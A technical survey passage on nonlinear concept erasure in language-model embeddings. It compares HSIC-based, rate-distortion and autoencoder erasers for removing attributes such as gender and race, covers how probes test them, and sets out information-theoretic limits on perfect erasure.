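The stronger condition, independence, can be expressed as zero covariance over a large enough set of functions. As *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) explains, two variables $A$ and $B$ are independent exactly when $\mathrm{Cov}(f(A), g(B)) = 0$ for all bounded continuous functions $f$ and $g$. LEACE makes the covariance zero only for linear functions. In the four-cluster example, each coordinate has zero covariance with $Z$, but the product $x_1x_2$ has a covariance of 0.5 with $Z$.

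Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, introduced a measure that covers all the functions in a kernel's RKHS at once, the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC). Let $\phi$ be the feature map of a kernel on the erased vectors, and let $Z$ have a 0-or-1 column for each category. HSIC is then the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance between $\phi(r(X))$ and $Z$. If category $i$ has share $p_i$ and mean feature vector $m_i$, and the overall mean is $m$, this equals

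$$\mathrm{HSIC}(r(X), Z) = \sum_i p_i^2 \,\lVert m_i - m \rVert^2 .$$

*Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out that linear kernels give the ordinary cross-covariance matrix. LEACE therefore already reduces this version of HSIC to zero. Other kernels can also detect nonlinear dependence. A kernel is *characteristic* if two different distributions always have different mean features. The Gaussian (RBF) and Laplace kernels are characteristic at any width, but a polynomial kernel of degree 2 is not, because its mean features depend only on means and covariances.

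With a characteristic kernel, zero HSIC means that every category has the same mean features and therefore the same distribution, so the representation is independent of the concept. The concept does not have to be categorical. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) shows that an HSIC test can detect any dependence, given enough data, if the kernel on each variable is characteristic. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) extends the equivalence between zero HSIC and independence to very general spaces.

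The usual estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the kernel value for erased vectors $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the two examples have the same concept label and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when examples with the same label are unusually similar to each other or unusually different from the rest.

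For the four clusters, take one point from each and the kernel $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$. The squared distance is 8 between two points with the same label and 4 between points with different labels. With $a = e^{-4\gamma}$, the formula gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{8},$$

which is positive for every $\gamma > 0$, although the linear version is zero.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on the kernel's width. It is 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.25$ but only 0.000012 for $\gamma = 0.0025$, although the label is equally easy to predict in both cases. In a real sample, noise could easily hide such a small value. If the kernel is instead very narrow, each point is similar only to itself, so the estimate stays the same however the labels are arranged. Programs therefore usually set the width from the data, for example to the median distance between points.

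The theory is weaker for kernel widths fitted to the data. For a fixed bounded kernel, *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) shows that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) also proves convergence for fixed kernels, but notes that no such result was known for kernels fitted to the data.

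### Editing before the feature map

Kernel versions of R-LACE and SAL map a vector to features first and then project the features. A new classifier can apply a second nonlinear map to the result. Methods based on HSIC reverse the order. They edit the vector, then apply the feature map to the edited vector to check for dependence:

$$\min_r \; \mathrm{HSIC}(r(X), Z).$$

In the circles example, projecting the degree-2 features made the two groups' means equal but left two new circles of different sizes. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would still be positive on the projected features. It is zero only when the two groups have the same distribution, as they do after $r(x) = x/\lVert x \rVert$.

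The stronger goal makes optimisation harder. Because $r$ now appears inside $\phi$, the problem has no closed-form solution like LEACE, and gradient steps may converge to a poor eraser. A constant $r$ also makes HSIC zero, so each method needs a way to preserve other information.

### FaRM and KRaM: spreading each group out

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, proposed FaRM, which uses a quantity from data compression instead of HSIC. For $n$ vectors of dimension $d$, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$, the *rate* is

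$$R(V) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,VV^\top\right).$$

The rate approximates the number of bits needed to store each vector with an error of about $\epsilon$. It is high when the vectors spread out in many directions and low when they lie close to a line or a point.

Let $V_j$ contain the erased vectors of category $j$. Without task labels, FaRM trains a neural network $r$ to maximise

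$$\sum_j p_j R(V_j) + R(V).$$

The sum spreads out the vectors within each category, so that members of the same group no longer resemble each other. The last term keeps the whole set varied. With task labels, FaRM fine-tunes the language model itself and maximises

$$-L_Y + \lambda\Big[\sum_j p_j R(V_j) - R(V)\Big],$$

where $L_Y$ is the task loss. The minus sign before $R(V)$ keeps the groups from simply spreading into separate regions.

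Neither objective measures independence, because the rate depends on a group's vectors only through $V_jV_j^\top$, which contains averages of products of two coordinates. The term in square brackets reaches its maximum of zero whenever these averages are the same in every group. This happens, for example, if every woman has the vector $w$ and every man has $-w$, even though a linear classifier could then identify everyone's gender.

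The version without task labels has the same limitation. Suppose one group lies at the four points $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, and the other lies at the same points rotated by 45 degrees. Both groups spread equally in all directions, so the objective reaches its maximum for vectors of length one. Yet a nonlinear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. The objective does not exclude such arrangements, though training may avoid them in practice.

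In the original experiments on biographies encoded with frozen BERT, FaRM reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to the 53.9% from always guessing the more common gender. INLP reduced it only to 94.9%. But FaRM also reduced accuracy at predicting profession from 80.9% to 55.8%, compared with 77.8% for INLP. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi suggest that this loss came from the correlation between gender and profession. The correlation cannot explain all of the loss, because later methods preserved far more profession accuracy with similar gender leakage.

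FaRM can also remove several attributes at once. On one set of tweets, a probe trained after an adversarial method scored only about two points above the baseline on age and on gender, but 9.1 points above it on their combination, such as "older woman". With FaRM, the gap on the combination was at most 0.7 points.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, changed the objective because spreading each group out can expand the whole space and leave the groups separable. Shrinking the whole space instead would push all the vectors together and destroy other information. Their method, KRaM, therefore tries to keep the overall rate near its original value $b = R(X)$:

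$$\max_r \; \tfrac12\log_2\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,(V^\top V)\odot L\right) - \lambda\,\big|R(V) - b\big| .$$

The matrix $L$ contains the similarity between each pair of concept labels, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For a categorical concept, $L_{ij}$ is 1 if labels $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise, and the objective again depends only on averages of products of two coordinates.

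The advantage of KRaM is that $L$ can also hold similarities between numbers or lists of numbers. When KRaM erased the share of African-American residents from a dataset of US communities, the mean squared error of a network predicting that share rose from 0.030 to 0.104, compared with 0.251 for random vectors. The error in predicting crime rates also rose, from 0.046 to 0.069. In another test, KRaM removed six scores for mentions of different religions from GPT-3.5 vectors of online comments, and accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

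### LEOPARD: matching distributions with a projection

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* criticises these methods for training functions that start out invertible and become only nearly non-invertible. An invertible function loses no information, so it can only hide a concept, not remove it. The paper's method, LEOPARD, uses an orthogonal projection that discards all but $q$ of the $d$ dimensions.

LEOPARD writes the projection as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has $q$ columns, and trains $U$ to minimise

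$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert_F^2 + \lVert m_1 - m_0\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the columns of $U$ close to perpendicular and of length one. The second is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the squared distance between the two groups' mean features after projection. For a binary concept, HSIC is this squared distance multiplied by $2p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is one group's share, so the two measures reach zero together. LEOPARD sums Gaussian kernels of five widths so that the result depends less on any one width. After training, it replaces $UU^\top$ with the nearest true projection.

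Strong linear signals were hard to remove through training, even though matching whole distributions also matches their means in theory. A second version therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. For the same number of remaining dimensions, this version usually made gender or race harder to recover.

The table shows results from the same paper for biographies encoded with frozen BERT. Always guessing the more common gender achieves 53.5% accuracy. The LEOPARD rows include the LEACE step.

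| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD leaked slightly less than FaRM and KRaM, and its profession accuracy was about 10 points higher than FaRM's and 14 points higher than KRaM's. Keeping 250 dimensions gave 70.1% profession accuracy and reduced the correlation between a profession's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women from 0.84 to 0.13.

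The eraser's main weakness is that it is linear. Projecting the two circles onto any line leaves one group more spread out than the other, so only $P = 0$ would make their distributions equal. A similar problem occurred when erasing race from representations of tweets. After LEOPARD reduced the vectors to 15 dimensions, a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. With either FaRM or KRaM, race accuracy was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%.

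### Obliviator: erasing in rounds

Akbari and colleagues minimise HSIC with Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser that works in rounds to remove the concept gradually. Let $X^{(i)}$ be the vectors at the start of round $i$. Each round has two steps.

The first trains a small neural network, the encoder, whose output is $W$. It minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(W,Z) - \tau_1\mathrm{HSIC}(W,X) - \tau_2\mathrm{HSIC}(W,X^{(i)}) - \tau_3\mathrm{HSIC}(W,Y).$$

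The first term removes the concept, and the others preserve dependence on the original vectors $X$, the current vectors $X^{(i)}$ and the task label $Y$. The last term is dropped when there are no task labels. Even with labels, the terms for $X$ and $X^{(i)}$ help protect useful features that are only weakly related to $Y$ and might otherwise be lost during training.

The second step chooses new coordinates for the encoder's output. Each candidate is a function of $W$ in an RKHS, represented by a list of weights $v$ on the features of $W$. If $C_A$ is the cross-covariance between the features of a variable $A$ and those of $W$, the step solves

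$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \; \lVert C_{X^{(i)}}v\rVert^2 + \tau_4\lVert C_X v\rVert^2 + \tau_5\lVert C_Y v\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C_Z v = 0 .$$

The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix restricted to the directions that satisfy the constraint. Obliviator keeps the eigenvectors with large enough eigenvalues and uses the corresponding functions of $W$ as the input $X^{(i+1)}$ for the next round.

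On its own, the second step would share the weakness of other linear erasers in feature space, because $C_Z v = 0$ removes only the covariance within that space. But the next encoder starts from the resulting coordinates and minimises HSIC with a new feature map, so it can remove remaining nonlinear traces of the concept.

Working in rounds clearly helped. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with the same loss, gender accuracy fell at first but levelled off above chance, even with four hidden layers. The last part of erasure was the slowest. On frozen BERT vectors without task labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, reducing it from 63% to chance took 4,226 of the total 4,364 seconds.

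Obliviator improved most on earlier methods when the BERT models had been fine-tuned for the task and the eraser had access to task labels. The best earlier method left accuracy in predicting the concept 12 points above chance for race in tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, 13 points for race in tweets labelled by sentiment, and 14 points for gender in biographies. Obliviator reduced accuracy to chance in all three.

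Results also depended on the model that produced the vectors. On GPT-2, Obliviator's trade-off was similar to that on BERT, while FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy almost to chance. On LLaMA and DeepSeek, Obliviator kept more profession accuracy than on BERT, and on DeepSeek with task labels it reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to more capable models separating gender and profession better. The models also differ in vector size, from 768 numbers for BERT to 4,096 for DeepSeek, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

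Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when the sample was skewed. Akbari and colleagues used tweets labelled "happy" or "sad" and varied the racial mix within each group, using dialect as the label for race. In the 80:20 split, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure, which was done without task labels.

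| Race accuracy | 50:50 split | 60:40 split | 70:30 split | 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the pattern to bias in the HSIC estimate, because a skewed sample misrepresents how race and language are related in the population. But even with a perfect estimate, removing information about race would also remove information about sentiment within the skewed sample, because the two are correlated there.

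### A decoder that receives the concept

Simai and colleagues keep HSIC for removing the concept but use a different method to preserve everything else. They train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each vector into a code and a decoder reconstructs the vector from it. The encoder is the eraser $r$. The decoder $D$ receives both the code and the true concept label, and training minimises

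$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert x_i - D(r(x_i), z_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(r(X), Z).$$

The decoder is given the person's gender, so the code only needs to contain the other information that helps reconstruct the vector. Training $r$ requires concept labels but no task labels, and applying it requires neither.

The paper argues that reconstruction preserves information more reliably than Obliviator's HSIC terms. Multiplying every code by a small number loses no information, since dividing by the same number recovers the original codes. But it can make HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel arbitrarily small. The HSIC between the code and $X$ therefore depends partly on how well the code suits the kernel.

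The same problem could affect the penalty, because the encoder could lower it by shrinking the codes without removing the concept. The program therefore scales each code to length one before computing HSIC. The penalty then cannot detect a concept encoded only in the length of a code, as in the concentric circles. But storing it there would help little, because the decoder receives the concept anyway.

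Earlier researchers had used autoencoders whose decoder receives the concept. In a comparison on tweets by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, one such method left race accuracy at 53.3% and sentiment accuracy at 66.5%. KRaM left race accuracy about the same, at 54.0%, but kept sentiment accuracy at 72.4%. The newer autoencoder did much better against its competitors. The table compares it with Obliviator on biographies encoded by four frozen models, at roughly equal gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without task labels, while the autoencoder used no task labels.

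| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Simai and colleagues report the best trade-off from five runs of each method. On LLaMA, the comparison also stops about nine points above the majority-class accuracy of 53.7%, so it does not show what would be lost with complete erasure.

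The 512-dimensional code is not in the original space, so a language model cannot continue from it directly. Decoding every code with the same concept value would return the vectors to the original space without restoring the concept, but small reconstruction errors can then accumulate. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones while the model wrote text, the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction rather than the change of concept.

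### What the autoencoder theorem proves

The theorem assumes that each representation is $X = f(U, Z)$, where $Z$ is the concept and $U$ is everything else. It also assumes that $U$ and $Z$ are independent, that different pairs $(U, Z)$ always give different vectors, and that all the variables are discrete. Under these assumptions, if training achieves perfect reconstruction, $D(r(X), Z) = X$, and makes $r(X)$ exactly independent of $Z$, then $r(X)$ keeps as much information about $X$ as any deterministic code independent of $Z$ can.

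The proof is short. Let $H(A \mid B)$ be the uncertainty that remains about $A$ once $B$ is known. Since $r(X)$ depends only on $X$ and is independent of $Z$,

$$I(r(X);X) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid r(X), Z).$$

With perfect reconstruction, the code and the concept together determine $X$, so the last term is zero. The result is $H(X\mid Z)$, which equals $H(U)$ when $U$ and $Z$ are independent. Uncertainty cannot be negative, so no other independent code can keep more information.

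The protection against classifiers is therefore an assumption of the theorem. If $r(X)$ is independent of $Z$, no classifier can recover $Z$ from it, with or without an autoencoder. The theorem's own result is that perfect reconstruction makes the code as informative as possible.

Even maximal information may be useless for a task. Suppose half of all women and half of all men are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and the representation contains only gender and profession. An encoder could assign these codes:

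| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | a | b |
| Man | b | a |

Each code is equally common among women and men, so it is independent of gender. The decoder is given the gender as well as the code and can reconstruct the profession perfectly, so all the conditions of the theorem hold. Yet half the people with code "a" are nurses and half are surgeons, so a classifier given only the code cannot predict profession at all. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows both the code and $Z$ can recover $U$.

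Simai and colleagues rule out this case only in a separate result about converting one concept value to another, which assumes that $U$ has no such symmetry. If 60% of each gender were nurses, for example, the symmetry would be broken and the swapped codes would depend on gender. The high profession accuracy in their experiments also shows that the trained encoders did not swap professions in this way.

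The assumption that $U$ and $Z$ are independent is harder to defend for real biographies, since nurses are more often women and surgeons more often men. If profession is part of $U$, no code that is independent of gender can preserve all of $U$ for a classifier. If 80% of women were nurses and 80% of men were surgeons, the swapped table would be the only way, apart from renaming the codes, to achieve both perfect reconstruction and independence.

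Simai and colleagues tested weaker violations of the assumption with synthetic data. $U$ had three independent coordinates, and the concept had four equally common categories that depended on the first coordinate to an adjustable degree. However strong this dependence was, a neural network trained on the codes predicted the concept with about 25% accuracy, the chance level. The other two coordinates remained almost perfectly predictable, while the first became gradually harder to predict as its link with the concept grew. The method mainly removed information that overlapped with the concept, although three known coordinates are a much simpler case than a language model's vectors.

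The paper also bounds the information lost when reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose that, for a fixed concept value, any change in $X$ corresponds to a change in $U$ at most $c$ times as large. If the mean squared reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, someone with the code and the concept can then recover $U$ with a mean squared error of at most $c^2\varepsilon$. The paper gives no corresponding bound on leakage, meaning how well a classifier could predict the concept when HSIC is small but positive.

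Training may not reach the theorem's conditions. The networks have limited capacity, and gradient steps on a non-convex loss can stop at a poor solution. The program estimates HSIC from batches of 16,384 examples and approximates the kernel with a finite list of random features. With a finite $\lambda$, the loss also allows some dependence on the concept in exchange for better reconstruction. Simai and colleagues therefore present the theorem as a description of the ideal solution and do not claim that training finds it.

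### What a failed attack establishes

The evidence for independence therefore comes from testing trained erasers. If a probe predicts the concept better than chance on new examples, some information about the concept remains. A probe's failure doesn't establish independence, because a different kind of classifier, or the same kind trained differently or on more examples, might still predict the concept.

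Akbari and colleagues tested a single encoder with four hidden layers. Neural networks trained on its output predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. After Obliviator's eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the same kind of neural network did about as well as the support vector machine. The first networks' failure was misleading because the encoder's output still contained information about gender that they had not learned to use.

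Weak probes may also explain some early successes. The table compares FaRM's original results on fine-tuned BERT models with later tests by Akbari and colleagues. All figures are percentage points above the majority-class baseline.

| Task and erased concept | FaRM, original test | Best earlier method, later test |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in tweets, race | 0.3 | 12 |
| Sentiment of tweets, race | 0.2 | 13 |
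| Professions, gender | 7.4 | 14 |

The original test used a standard neural network and reported F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The later test reported the highest accuracy from three neural networks and seven support vector machines. FaRM was among the methods in the later comparison, so its leakage there was at least as high as the figure in the last column. The metrics and training runs differ, but a gap of more than ten points is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

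The strongest type of probe also varies between datasets. On the autoencoder's codes for biographies, three additional types of probe reached between 54.3% and 56.8% for gender, against a baseline of 53.7%. For race in the mention dataset, where the baseline was 50.1%, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% and a neural network reached 52.9%, so testing with the neural network alone would have missed more than half of the measured leakage.

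Akbari and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy on its own training data. A large network can usually memorise labels if the vectors differ enough, so failure to fit even the training data suggests that the two groups overlap closely. During Obliviator's erasure, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. This is stronger evidence than failure on new examples alone, but it still depends on the network and how well it was trained.

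A *permutation test* with HSIC checks whether the codes are independent of the concept without training a classifier. It computes HSIC between the codes and the true labels, then recomputes it many times with the labels shuffled. The test rejects independence if the value for the true labels is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled values. When the codes are independent of the concept, the test wrongly rejects independence about 5% of the time.

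Simai and colleagues ran this test on new tweets, using 20 separate samples of each size. The table shows how many led to rejection.

| Dataset | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions | Autoencoder codes | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment | Autoencoder codes | 0 | 4 | 10 |

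Erasure had reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 for mentions and 67 for sentiment, so the remaining dependence was small. With 5,000 tweets, however, the test rejected independence 13 times for mentions and 10 times for sentiment, when chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20. On the sentiment dataset, the three additional types of probe had all stayed within one point of the baseline. Those probes could therefore hardly predict race, but the codes still depended on it, so the theorem's central condition did not hold exactly.

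## How much information perfect erasure can keep

An eraser whose output is independent of the concept must lose at least as much information as the representation contains about that concept. For a binary concept such as gender, that is at most one bit. If no vector occurs in both groups, an eraser built using the exact frequency of each vector can keep all the other information. In practice, those frequencies have to be estimated from samples. *LEACE* conjectures that reliable nonlinear erasure is computationally infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data are generated.

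### The bound

The *entropy* of a representation, $H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$, measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely vectors have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. The mutual information is $I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$, where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that if $r(X)$ reveals nothing about $Z$, then

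$$I(r(X);X) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

The eraser may make random choices, but it otherwise uses only $X$. For someone who already knows $X$, the output therefore adds no information about $Z$, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(r(X);X) = I(r(X);Z) + I(r(X);X\mid Z).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term is at most $H(X\mid Z)$, the same limit as in the autoencoder theorem by Simai and colleagues, which covered only deterministic erasers. The term reaches this limit exactly when the output and the concept together determine the original vector.

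The smallest possible loss is therefore $H(X) - H(X\mid Z) = I(X;Z)$, which is never more than the entropy of the concept itself.

The paper assumes that the eraser sees the vector but not the concept label. It also assumes that the vectors, outputs and concept categories are all finite in number, that there are more possible vectors than categories, and that no vector occurs in two groups. It justifies the finiteness assumption with the example of word embeddings, since English has a finite number of words. The bound needs only the first assumption and a finite entropy, but the others help show what an eraser can achieve.

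If there are more vectors than categories, an eraser can always keep some information. It can output 0 or 1, with each vector's probability of producing a 1 chosen so that the average probability is the same in every category. This imposes one linear condition per category. Since there are fewer conditions than vectors, there is always a solution in which the vectors' probabilities are not all equal.

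If the groups share no vectors, $X$ determines $Z$, so an eraser can treat women's and men's vectors differently without receiving gender labels. This assumption is roughly true of BERT vectors for biographies, from which classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy before erasure.

### Pairing vectors across groups

Suppose there are eight equally likely vectors, four for women and four for men. An eraser pairs each woman's vector with a different man's vector and gives both the same output. Each of the four outputs is then equally common among women and men, so the output reveals nothing about gender. The output has an entropy of 2 bits, so the eraser keeps 2 of the original 3 bits. This equals $H(X\mid Z)$, so the eraser reaches the bound.

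The paper calls such an eraser a *perfect erasure function*. It maps each group one-to-one onto the same set of outputs. Each output must be equally likely in every group, so the groups must have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order.

Reaching the bound does not guarantee that the output is useful for a task, as with the autoencoder's swapped codes. Suppose two of the four women and two of the four men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. All 24 possible pairings keep exactly 2 bits, but only 4 of them reveal everyone's profession. Another 4 reveal nothing about it, and with the other 16, the best guess of a person's profession is right 75% of the time.

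### Trading leakage for information

An eraser that may leak a little can keep more. The smallest leakage possible while keeping at least $u$ bits is

$$\epsilon(u) = \inf_r \{\, I(r(X);Z) : I(r(X);X) \ge u \,\}.$$

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) calls this curve the *privacy funnel* and places it between two lines, each of which the curve reaches for some data:

$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X\mid Z)\} \;\le\; \epsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(X;Z)}{H(X)}.$$

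The lower line follows from the chain-rule equation above, since the second term on the right-hand side is at most $H(X\mid Z)$. An eraser can always reach the upper line by returning the original vector with probability $u/H(X)$ and a blank otherwise.

In the example with eight vectors, the lines show that an eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits and need not leak more than 0.83. It can leak only 0.5 bits by using the paired outputs and also revealing the person's gender in a randomly chosen half of cases. The same method reaches the lower line whenever a perfect eraser reaches $H(X\mid Z)$. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes the upper line as the minimum leakage, but it is only an upper limit on that minimum.

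### When the groups have different probabilities

Suppose two groups of equal size each have two vectors. In group A, both vectors have probability 1/2. In group B, one has probability 3/4 and the other 1/4. No one-to-one pairing of A's vectors with B's gives perfect erasure, because an output shared by the 3/4 vector and a 1/2 vector would be more common in group B.

The eraser can fix this by making random choices. It sends group A's vectors to outputs $a$ and $b$. In group B, it sends the vector with probability 3/4 to $a$ two thirds of the time and to $b$ otherwise, and always sends the vector with probability 1/4 to $b$. Both outputs then have probability 1/2 in each group. The table shows how often each combination occurs within group B.

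| Vector in group B | Output $a$ | Output $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

A table like this is a *coupling*, a joint distribution whose row and column totals match two given distributions. If $P_i$ is the distribution of vectors in group $i$ and $Q$ is the distribution of outputs, the information kept within the group is

$$H(P_i) + H(Q) - H(\text{coupling}).$$

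The best choice for a given $Q$ is therefore the *minimum entropy coupling*, the one with the lowest joint entropy. The coupling above has an entropy of 1.5 bits and keeps $0.811 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.311$ bits in group B. Choosing the output independently of the vector would also make both outputs equally likely, but would keep no information.

Finding the minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum for two distributions. It repeatedly picks the outcome with the largest remaining probability in each distribution, assigns the smaller of the two probabilities to that pair of outcomes, and subtracts it from both. In the example, this gives the table above.

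The eraser also has to choose $Q$, ideally to maximise

$$H(Q) - \sum_i p_i\, H_{\min}(P_i, Q),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples in group $i$ and $H_{\min}$ is the entropy of the minimum entropy coupling. The paper tries each group's own distribution as $Q$, along with one found by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide which candidates to test. It then keeps the best of these.

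### Extra outputs can close the gap

The paper states that groups with different lists of probabilities cannot reach the bound, but its argument assumes that each vector always produces the same output. In the example, adding a third output and assigning some outputs at random is enough to reach the bound. The outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both groups. In group A, one vector always goes to $a$, and the other goes to $b$ or $c$ with equal probability. In group B, the 3/4 vector goes to $a$ two thirds of the time and to $b$ otherwise, and the 1/4 vector always goes to $c$. Anyone who knows the group and the output can therefore identify the vector.

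| Output probabilities | Information kept, in bits |
|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4 | 0.561 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.656 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.906 |
| Upper bound, $H(X\mid Z)$ | 0.906 |

Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, study when an output can reach the bound and show that it is enough to consider outputs that list one vector from each group. If the groups share no vectors, the eraser can put the real vector in its own group's place and fill each remaining place with a random draw from the corresponding group. For gender, the output is one woman's vector and one man's vector, only one of which is real. The pair has the same distribution whichever is real, so it reveals nothing about gender, but someone who knows the gender can pick out the real vector. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and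 Without Direct Access*, likewise note that earlier bounds for zero leakage are tight when the data determine the private attribute.

This construction meets the bound but may work poorly for a given task. If half of each gender are nurses and half are surgeons, a random woman and a random man have different professions half the time. A classifier given the pair could predict the real person's profession with only 75% accuracy. Drawing the second person from the same profession would raise the accuracy to 100% without changing the leakage or the number of bits kept.

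Erasers cannot always reach the bound if groups share vectors. For a binary concept, Coban and colleagues prove that an eraser can reach it if and only if each shared vector has the same probability in both groups. With more categories, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose there are three vectors and three groups, and each group contains a different pair of vectors, each with probability 1/2. This meets the condition, but no eraser that sees only the vector can reach the bound.

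Deciding whether the bound is reachable is NP-complete in general. Coban and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of categories but only polynomially with the number of vectors, so the difficulty comes from concepts with many categories.

### Tests on synthetic data and text embeddings

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* first tests its erasure functions on synthetic data, with 10,000 three-dimensional vectors sampled from each of two groups. It uses classifiers to estimate how much information the outputs contain about the concept and about which vector produced them. When the groups had matching probabilities, whether uniform or Gaussian, the functions removed all information about the concept and kept as much other information as the bound allows. When the probabilities differed, they still removed all information about the concept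 but kept less than the bound allows, and Bayesian optimisation helped slightly.

None of the competing methods combined low leakage with high retention. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept. DCA, which uses an approximation to optimise the funnel trade-off directly, did the same. FaRM and KRaM removed the concept but lost much of the other information.

The paper then erases religion from embeddings of online comments, using six categories: Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and other. The embeddings, which it calls GPT-4 representations, come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and have 3,072 dimensions. The new eraser leaked less about religion than the competing methods. A neural network could reconstruct the original embeddings from the new eraser's output about as well as from the outputs of FaRM, KRaM and DCA. Toxicity predictions also depended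 less on religion, with only a small increase in error.

This result is weaker than the synthetic one because the eraser no longer had the true probabilities. Bayesian optimisation gave no improvement on these embeddings, which the paper attributes to their high dimension.

### Why the distribution is hard to estimate

In a real sample, almost every vector is different. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men, each vector makes up 1/10,000 of its group, so any one-to-one pairing of women's and men's vectors reaches the bound on that sample. But the pairing doesn't show how to erase a new person's vector. That requires knowing how likely each region of the space is in each group.

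The paper uses kernel density estimation, which estimates a higher density where more sampled vectors lie nearby. For a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error typically shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Halving the error takes about 3.4 times as many examples in three dimensions, but $2^{769}$ times as many in 3,072. Real embeddings probably vary mainly in far fewer dimensions, so the problem is easier than this but still hard.

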